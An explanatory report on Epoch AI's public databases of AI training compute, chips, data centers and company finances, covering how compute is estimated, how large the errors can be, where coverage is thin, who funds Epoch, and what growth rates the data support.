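# Public data on AI models, computing clusters and company finances, and its use in forecasting AI

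## What the databases record and why forecasters need them

Several public databases record the computing power that developers use to train AI models, the chips and buildings that supply it, and the finances and staff of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs the largest set of them. It publishes most of its data through data hubs, which are regularly updated public databases with documentation, charts and downloads. Anyone can reuse the data if they credit Epoch AI. Researchers who forecast AI progress take many of their starting values from these hubs, and government bodies cite them.

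### Why forecasters count inputs

Forecasters ultimately want to know what AI systems will be able to do, but nobody can measure that before the systems exist. The resources behind them are easier to count. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at the AI developer OpenAI, made this argument in a 2018 analysis often cited as *AI and Compute* but published as *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. It gives three drivers of progress: better algorithms, data, and the amount of computing power ("compute") available for training. Compute is easier to track than the other two because it comes in units that an outsider can add up.

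Analysts can also observe some inputs to AI development before they are used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used construction progress and permit applications to forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027. An analyst could therefore estimate the site's computing power almost two years before anyone could train a model on all of it.

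Forecasters also need the databases because developers publish little. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that most information about AI will by default stay with a few people who work closely on it, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. Outsiders have to work out the other developers' capacity themselves.

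The amount of compute used to train a model doesn't measure the model's importance, as an example in the 2018 analysis shows. The researchers who in 2017 introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, used roughly one nine-hundredth of the compute that OpenAI estimated for an earlier neural translation system. A forecaster who watched only compute would have missed the more important of the two systems.

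### The units

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. FLOP/s is the number of these steps per second. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that a developer uses to train a model. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards with a peak speed of about 1.6 trillion FLOP/s each. OpenAI estimated the total at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, assuming the cards ran at a third of their peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times as much as AlexNet, and lists it as the largest known training run.

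Developers now train on accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialised for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. These chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 H100e per chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases the conversion on rated speed, measured as peak 8-bit operations per second, but a chip may fall well short of its rating in practice.

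Electrical power is another measure of a data center's size. IT power capacity is the power available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead and is typically about 1.3 times as large, so a site with 1 gigawatt (GW) of facility power has about 0.77 GW for its computers. Confusing the two leads to large errors. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

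Revenue figures can mislead in a similar way. The run rate, or annualized revenue, is a company's revenue over a recent short period, scaled up to a full year. Recognised revenue is what the company books for a past period under accounting rules. Suppose a company books $100 million in January and $100 million more in each following month, until it reaches $1.2 billion in December. Its run rate at the end of the year is $14.4 billion, while its recognised revenue for the year is $7.8 billion. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them is larger when a company grows faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $13 billion in August 2025, up from $5 billion at the start of that year. Both of these figures are run rates, so neither is OpenAI's total revenue for 2025.

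### From one chart to a set of databases

Amodei and Hernandez started the practice of tracking training compute with their 2018 chart. They plotted 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough for a trend spanning several orders of magnitude.

The trend rested on only fifteen systems, though, and was soon disputed. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that led in 2017. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the matter by assembling data on 123 models, about three times as many as earlier collections held. Some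 of the data came from three other tracking projects. They found that compute doubled roughly every 20 months before 2010 and every six months afterwards. The very large models that companies began to build in late 2015 seemed to follow a separate trend, with compute doubling about every ten months.

Sevilla and colleagues blamed the earlier disagreement on small samples and on the assumption that all models follow one trend. Their own large-scale trend was based on only 16 models, with doubling times ranging from 7.7 to 17.1 months, and they said they were not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular models. These differences greatly affect forecasts. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months, and 64-fold if it doubles every ten months.

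Epoch AI grew out of this collection. An early Epoch report dates the organization's founding to April 2022, although its website now gives 2021. In June 2024 Epoch opened its first data hub, with one dataset of more than 800 historically significant models and another of more than 180 models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP.

Epoch next added data on the hardware and companies behind the models. In 2025 it released a dataset of GPU clusters, which are large groups of accelerators installed on one campus. It added a hub on company finances in September and the Frontier Data Centers Hub in November. The Frontier Data Centers Hub began with 13 sites in the United States, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch has to estimate this share, called the dataset's coverage, because nobody has a full count of the world's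 chips.

Epoch published estimates of chip sales on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigned those chips to their owners. Ownership data don't show who trains models on the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch's explorer of chip users, launched in September, addresses this gap. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, the range that the estimators believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

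The table lists the main datasets as of November 2026. It follows Epoch AI's published descriptions, including *AI models* and *AI companies*.

| Dataset | What it counts | Main kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| AI Models | Training compute, size, training data, cost and hardware of over 3,500 models since 1950 | Research papers, literature reviews, conference proceedings |
| GPU Clusters | Over 500 clusters and supercomputers | Company disclosures, media reports |
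| AI Data Centers | Computing power, electrical power, cost and construction timeline of large sites | Satellite images, permits, company disclosures |
| AI Chip Sales | Accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Earnings reports, analysts' estimates, media reports |
| AI Chip Owners | How those chips divide among cloud companies, xAI and Chinese customers | The chip sales estimates, vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates |
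| AI Chip Users | Computing power that five leading developers use | Power disclosures, financial filings, analysts' estimates |
| AI Companies | Revenue, funding, staff, product usage and compute spending | Company disclosures, media reports |
| Frontier Lab Hiring | Job openings at Anthropic and OpenAI | Daily archive of the companies' postings |
| Benchmarks | Model scores on more than 40 tests | Developers' and third parties' results, Epoch's own test runs |
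| Polling on AI Usage | How employed Americans use AI at work | Surveys |

Epoch AI also catalogues more than 170 accelerators, estimates chip designers' use of wafers, packaging and memory, and keeps data from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 American survey panelists. Smaller datasets cover biological AI models, software vulnerabilities and the use of AI in mathematics papers.

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Epoch's staff can look at a satellite image or a job posting themselves, but for revenue and chip sales they depend on what companies, journalists and analysts choose to report. Some datasets are also used to produce others, so an error in the chip sales estimates carries over into the ownership figures.

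### Other trackers

Other organisations also do this kind of work, though Epoch's director argues that none does quite the same thing. The main commercial counterpart is SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that sells subscribers detailed data on chips and data centers. Artificial Analysis, also a company, tests and compares AI models. It publishes its headline results for free and sells further analysis. The Stanford AI Index is a free yearly compilation of data on AI, and Our World in Data offers free charts on long-run global trends, including AI. TOP500 publishes a free ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, but it relies on operators to submit results from a standard numerical test, so it omits AI companies that submit nothing.

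These sources are less independent of one another than they look. Epoch AI relies heavily on research that analysts share publicly, and warns readers not to treat its ownership data as a substitute for proprietary research. The AI Index, in turn, has commissioned work from Epoch, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, said in a survey for Epoch's 2025 impact report that his colleagues at the Index use Epoch's material extensively. When two trackers agree on a number, it helps to check first whether one copied it from the other.

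### Who pays for Epoch

Most of Epoch's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists about $47.8 million in grants from it since 2022, roughly 95% of all the donations for which the page gives an amount. Almost half of that came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Another grant, of $2.7 million in March 2026, was specifically for tracking data centers. Coefficient Giving also uses Epoch's work. In a testimonial in Epoch's impact report for 2025 (Epoch AI, 2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving said that Epoch's reports had often supplied parameter values for the funder's analysis of AI timelines, which informs its grants.

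AI companies also pay Epoch for work. OpenAI commissioned a mathematics benchmark, Google DeepMind a report on AI in 2030 and several evaluations, xAI an evaluation of its models, and Anthropic a small pilot for a benchmark. Four of the five developers whose computing power Epoch estimates have been its clients. The institute also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that they would gain value in the scenarios where its work matters most.

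Epoch AI says it does not lobby or recommend policies, and it commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Before taking on a partner, it asks, among other things, whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It prefers to make its work public but makes exceptions, such as consulting for governments on sensitive topics.

Epoch's commitment to disclosure follows a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models that it announced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model, which scored a little over 25% on the test, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an Epoch contractor complained that many people who worked on the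 problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025).

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the full terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly but was free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, so the agreement only partly explains Epoch's silence. Sevilla later conceded that OpenAI's access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results, and promised that Epoch would keep ownership of future benchmarks and name their funders on release.

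The complaint about FrontierMath, a test whose problems are mostly secret, was about concealed funding and privileged access. Anyone can download the databases on compute and finance, and none of the work with AI developers that Epoch lists was for building them. An outsider who doubts an entry can look up its source and redo the estimate, which nobody could do with FrontierMath.

A second controversy followed in April 2025, when Besiroglu and three other employees left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) described the backlash against him. Sevilla replied that Epoch employs people with very different beliefs about AI and that founding companies is not its purpose. He wrote that Epoch might negotiate a deal at a fair price with departing staff who want to make money from work they did there.

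## The training compute of AI models

The AI Models database is Epoch's oldest dataset, and training compute is one of its most important columns. Developers of the largest models seldom publish this figure, so Epoch estimates it from other information they release. A growth rate calculated from the database depends on the quality of those estimates and on which models Epoch could make them for.

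### How a model enters the database

Epoch AI includes a model in its database if it learns from data, someone has trained it, and reliable documents show that it exists. Epoch's *Inclusion* gives two early examples. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, is in the database although it has no paper of its own. A theoretical work on neural-analog reinforcement systems isn't, because it came with no trained model.

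Epoch marks a model as notable if it meets at least one further criterion: more than 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a high training cost, historical significance, or the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch made an exception for GraphCast, a weather forecasting model whose developers compared it with other systems on a weather database. Staff can also add models at their discretion. About 30% of the models in the database are notable.

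The cost test gets stricter over time. A model must have cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. If the most expensive is Grok 4, whose training cost Epoch AI estimates at $490 million, the threshold is now $4.9 million.

Epoch AI's staff find new models by reading literature reviews, conference proceedings, company announcements and news coverage, and by running an automated Google search every week. They aim to add the most prominent releases within days and other major models within two weeks. Less prominent models can take months to be added, so the last few months of any chart are incomplete.

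Coverage also varies by field and period. In June 2026 the database held 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onwards, but only 131 language models and 152 vision models from 2010 to 2018. It held 215 models of any kind from before 2010, which Epoch took from textbooks and reviews without searching systematically.

### Gaps in the records

A model can be in the database without a figure for its training compute. Epoch AI's *Records* lists how many entries each field had in November 2026, when the database held 3,731 models. Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training, and utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the training run achieved.

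| Field | Models with an entry | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Type of chip | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |
| Utilization | 63 | 2% |

The last row is important because anyone who estimates compute from hardware needs a value for utilization, and Epoch has to assume one for almost all models.

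The cost field has only 225 entries, which follow the method in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The method spreads the price of the chips over time, assigns the training run its share, and adds the cost of energy. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 3.5x a year. Over three years, the cost would grow 14-fold at the lower rate and 43-fold at the higher one.

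### From published details to FLOP

Training compute is simplest to determine when the developer reports it directly, as Inflection did for Inflection-2 (10²⁵ FLOP). Even then, Epoch AI has to check what the developer counted. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one combined step, and a developer who counts that step as one operation will report half as many operations as one who counts it as two. Epoch's *Estimation* counts it as two FLOP. It makes no adjustment for precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers.

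When the developer reports no total, Epoch can work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

OpenAI, for example, wrote that it had trained iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. A V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI didn't state the number format, but Epoch assumed 16-bit because a large company trained the model in 2020. Epoch also assumed a utilization of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

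Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak speed because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. A wrong guess about utilization within that range changes the compute estimate by less than a factor of two. A wrong guess about the number format can cause a larger error. The MedBERT paper says that the medical language model was trained for a week on one V100, but it doesn't give the format, and Epoch estimates that this alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

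Epoch prefers a different method where it can use it, which is to count the operations that the training must have required. In a standard neural network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, the word or piece of a word that a language model reads. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter and token for the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes twice as much again, so the total is 6 FLOP:

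training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any one token, Epoch counts only the parameters in use.

Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023, is one of the few recent large models with enough published detail for both methods. Meta reported that training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak speed of about 312 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilization of 40%, that comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported 70 billion parameters and one pass through 2 trillion tokens. Six times 70 billion times 2 trillion is 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, 9% more than the first estimate. The two estimates would be equal at a utilization of 43.5%, which is well within the usual range.

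Epoch AI lists both methods for Llama 2 70B and appears to record about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, halfway between their results. The entry also lists a utilization of 0.419, which is precisely 8.1 × 10²³ divided by the FLOP the chips could have performed at full speed in the reported hours. Epoch AI therefore seems to have calculated the utilization from the compute estimate, so a researcher can't use it to check that estimate.

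The factor of six is a rule of thumb that is less accurate for small models. Epoch counted the operations layer by layer for the original transformer of 2017, which was trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. A forward pass took about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token, and tripling that to include the backward pass gives a total of 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The rule of thumb, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 38% too high. The difference comes mainly from some 62 million parameters in the tables that turn words into numbers, which the model looks up without doing any arithmetic on them. These tables are a small part of a model with many billions of parameters, so the rule is more accurate for large models.

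### Inferring compute from test scores

Some developers publish neither the hardware nor the size of a model. Epoch then sometimes works backwards from how well the model does on benchmarks, since models with more training compute tend to score higher. It collects benchmark scores for models whose compute it knows and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. In its simplest form, with s for the score as a fraction of full marks, C for training compute, and a and b as the constants to fit, the curve is

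s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log C − b)))

Solved for compute, this becomes

log C = b + (1/a) × ln(s / (1 − s))

For each available benchmark, Epoch uses the undisclosed model's score to estimate its compute, then takes the median of these estimates. In the second formula, a difference of one percentage point changes the estimate greatly when a model gets nearly everything right, so scores on a benchmark that the best models have almost solved are a poor guide to how much compute they used.

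To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known compute of some models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2 was 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the true value of 3.0 × 10²⁴, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

The method is likely to overestimate the training compute of new models, as it did for DeepSeek-V2. Developers keep finding ways to get more performance from the same compute, and the estimate is too high for any model more efficient than those used to fit the curves. Epoch tried to reduce the problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It declined to apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released later than the other models in question. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1,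 which use extra compute while answering and so score higher than their training alone would explain.

Epoch advises researchers to exclude these inferred values from any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute. Suppose a researcher plots scores against compute for 50 models, and Epoch has inferred the compute of 11 of them from their scores. Those 11 points will lie close to the curve because Epoch used such a curve to place them, so the relationship will look tighter than it is. If one of the 11 models is unusually efficient, it will look like an ordinary model trained with more compute, and the researcher will miss its efficiency. Researchers can filter out the inferred values using the database's field for the estimation method.

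A study of growth over time can use these estimates with less risk, because they are not inferred from a model's date. Epoch AI added 11 of them, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to a study of compute growth inside and outside China, and reported that they made no noticeable difference to the results. However, the estimates still tend to be too high for newer models, which would make growth look somewhat too fast.

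### How wrong the estimates can be

Epoch gives most records one of three confidence labels. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded one. The factor is 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". A value is labeled Confident if it was reported directly, or if it was estimated from hardware and only the utilization is unknown. The estimate for MedBERT is labeled Likely because the model's number format is also unknown.

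Each confidence label describes the most uncertain of the values that Epoch has for a model's compute, parameters and training data. About 95% of the records have a label, but only 38% have a compute figure, so the label often describes a value other than compute.

Errors of this size can badly distort an estimated growth rate. Suppose compute grows 5x a year for three years, or 125-fold in total. An analyst who compares only the first and last models, and whose figure for the last one is 3 times too high, will calculate 375-fold growth, or 7.2x a year (the cube root of 375). If the last figure is 3 times too low, the analyst will calculate 3.5x a year.

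| Label of the last model | 90% interval | Growth per year if its figure is at the top of the interval | Growth per year if its figure is at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x | 7.2x | 3.5x |
| Likely | within 10x | 10.8x | 2.3x |
| Speculative | within 31x | 15.7x | 1.6x |

Errors in compute estimates affect the measured growth rate less over a longer period. Over ten years, a threefold error in the last figure changes a rate of 5x a year only to 5.6x or 4.5x. Including more models also reduces the effect, provided that their errors are independent. With 40 models spread evenly over five years, all rated Confident, errors in the estimates would leave the measured rate between about 4.4x and 5.6x nine times out of ten. If all were rated Likely, the range would be 3.9x to 6.4x.

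If Epoch assumed too high a utilization for every model, all its compute estimates would be too high by the same factor, but the growth rate would still be correct. A change in estimation methods over time, however, can bias the growth rate. Estimates for older models rest mostly on published sizes and hardware, while for many recent ones Epoch has to use test scores, cost statements or press reports. If those newer methods consistently err in one direction, adding more models won't remove the bias.

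### The estimates for the largest models

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the best-known case of a compute estimate based on secondhand evidence. OpenAI didn't disclose its training details, so Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP from press reports about the hardware and the length of the run. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative record. Taken literally, that label's error band, a factor of 31 in either direction, would run from 6.8 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or from less than Llama 2 70B's training compute to more than Grok 4's.

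The true uncertainty is probably much smaller. Epoch AI labels the same estimate "low-precision", a step above "speculative", on a separate list of large models. A rough check is possible because Inflection wrote that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least as much compute as its predecessor, 10²⁵ FLOP, because it performs better. GPT-4 would then have taken at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to Epoch's estimate. This check depends on Inflection's knowledge of GPT-4's compute, which it had no obvious way to measure.

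The evidence on GPT-4.5, from early 2025, is less consistent. The same Epoch list, from about mid-2025, puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute, apparently based on benchmark scores. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as recalling that no single cluster had enough compute for the run and that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2025, Epoch's staff wrote that they expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, whose cost they estimated at about $500 million. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost about $63 million. OpenAI's older chips may have cost more per FLOP, but hardly eight times as much. Epoch's listed figure is probably too low by a factor of three or more.

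Epoch AI based its record estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, on what it knew about the training of the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It arrived at 246 million hours of work on H100 chips. Epoch warns that the estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. For example, Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* says xAI reported using ten times as much compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3 on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the developer's system rewards the good ones. This ratio helps in estimating Grok 4's compute only if one knows how much compute Grok 3's reinforcement learning used.

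Epoch's two numbers for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, imply a utilization of about 56%. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 8.9 × 10²⁶ in 246 million hours at full speed. Epoch considers a utilization of 30 to 50% typical. xAI may have done part of the training in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the numbers may be somewhat off.

Epoch's estimates of the electricity, carbon emissions, water and cost of training Grok 4 all depend on its estimate of chip-hours, and any error in the chip-hours changes them by the same proportion. Epoch multiplied the hours by the power of an H100, added allowances for other equipment and cooling, and got 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. It used that figure to calculate 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide and about 750 million liters of water. It estimated the cost once from chip rental prices and once from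 the purchase price of the hardware plus power, and got $490 million both times. The agreement supports the prices that Epoch used, but it doesn't test the chip-hours, because both calculations use the same estimate of them.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, continuing that pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text.

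Epoch's explanation centers on post-training, the later phase in which developers refine a model's answers, partly through reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning techniques then made post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer using them could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

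OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it didn't because that would have needed more experiments, compute and suitable training data than OpenAI had time for, as Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and customers were waiting for a model called GPT-5. Epoch presents this as a reconstruction from outside the company. Its account also counts only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, which use a good part of a developer's research compute.

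The GPT-5 case also raises the question of what counts as training compute, which the database can't settle. A developer may use a large model to write training text for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the smaller model's training compute should include the compute for the larger one. Reinforcement learning creates a similar difficulty, because the model generates many attempts and the developer may train it on only some of them. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token counts only the tokens the model learns from, so it leaves out the attempts the developer discards.

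OpenAI has published even less about its newest models. Artificial Analysis notes that the company has not disclosed the parameter count of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate how many operations were used to train the model. They also cannot reliably infer its training compute from test scores, because it is too different from the older models on which Epoch AI's curves are based. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then 14 months old, as the model with the largest known training run.

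### Which developers disclose, and which models count

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models shows which developers disclose information about training compute. Epoch searched recent releases, leaderboards and a large public repository for models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a threshold that also appears in European law, and found 33. Only one compute figure, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer. The nine entries with the best precision label were from Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Inflection and three Chinese developers, and none were from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

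Eight of the 33 models had no compute figure, and all eight came from OpenAI or Google. They included o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best models of the time. Epoch listed them because they performed well and their developers had enough hardware. It had slightly more information about Anthropic's models. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The recorded value of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is close to the middle of that ninefold range on a logarithmic scale. Epoch couldn't tell whether another 22 models were above the threshold.

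So the gaps aren't random. The record is best for companies that publish their models or advertise the size of their clusters, and worst for three of the companies most important to forecasters. Those companies' missing models could be larger than the recorded ones, in which case the database understates recent growth, but they could also be smaller, as the example of GPT-5 shows.

Models trained with less compute are hard to count because there are so many of them. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times as high as its projections. Its staff also have more trouble finding Chinese models, although Epoch believes this problem is small for the largest ones.

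Epoch's rules for sorting models also differ from page to page. The citation cut-off for notable models is 5,000 on one page, as described above, but 1,000 in the introduction to the database. That introduction and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) define "frontier" models as the top 10 by training compute at the time of their release, but the description of the database's fields defines them as the top 5. Epoch AI's *Changelog* mentions a clarification of the frontier rule in May 2025 without giving a number. A researcher who quotes "Epoch's frontier models" should therefore state which cut-off applies.

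Epoch AI compared growth rates in training compute for the top 5, 10 and 15 models and found no statistically significant difference.

The definition of notable models could matter more. Citations take years to accumulate, so a citation rule favours older models, and newer ones have to qualify in some other way, such as by having a high training cost. Selecting recent models for their cost also selects those trained with a lot of compute, which biases the trend upwards. Epoch didn't list the cost rule among the criteria for its main growth study in 2024, so that study is free of this bias, but later figures for notable models may not be.

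### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's 2024 study used data up to May 2024 and had three times as many compute estimates as the 2022 paper by Sevilla and colleagues. It summarized recent growth as 4–5x a year. The study of Chinese and other models used data up to January 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI published the latest figure, about 5x a year since 2020, along with its interval.

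| Sample | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x–11.8x |
| Top 10 of all models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| Top 10, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8x–4.1x |
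| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x–12.2x |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |
| Top 10 outside China, language and multimodal | 2018 to January 2025 | 4.8x | – |
| Top 10 in China, language and multimodal | late 2021 to January 2025 | 2.9x | – |
| Top 5 language models | since 2020 | 5x | 4x–6x |

Most of these rates fall between 4x and 5x, but they come from overlapping sets of models in one database, so they don't confirm one another as separate measurements would. The rate in the second row is very uncertain because it rests on only two years of data, and its interval runs from 1.5x to nearly 12x a year.

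Notable language models grew fast because they were catching up with the largest AI systems. They were small by comparison in 2017 and caught up around 2020, near the release of GPT-3. After that, they grew at about the same pace as the frontier, so a forecast that extended the 9.5x trend beyond that point would have been far too high.

Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from 2017, lowers the recent growth in training compute of the top 10 models from 4.2x to 3.3x a year, because they make growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Epoch excluded them as untypical because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That was reasonable for models up to early 2024, but the two programs look less exceptional now that developers put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which language models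 also generate much of their own training data.

The estimated growth rate also depends on how "largest models" is defined. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the training compute of the largest models doubled every ten months, which is only 2.3x a year. Epoch later adopted the top-10 rule because single outliers affected it less, and noted that the new definition made the trend noticeably faster.

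The growth rates in Epoch's study of China depend on its statistical choices. Epoch filtered 2,361 models down to 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere, then used a computer search to find a point at which the trend changed. With the method Epoch chose, compute outside China grew 4.8x a year. A different rule for choosing between the candidate trends gave 4.3x, a shorter minimum length for each segment of the trend gave 4.4x, and using only the single largest model at each time gave 4.2x. For China, the published rate was 2.9x, and the alternatives were 3.5x and 3.1x. Chinese developers would need about two years at 2.9x, or about 1.5 years at 3.5x, to reach the level that developers elsewhere had reached at the time of the study.

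(Epoch reports that 2,233 models were left in that study after it removed those without a date or a compute figure. Yet the November 2026 documentation counts only 1,429 models with a compute figure in a much larger database, so the two counts must follow different rules.)

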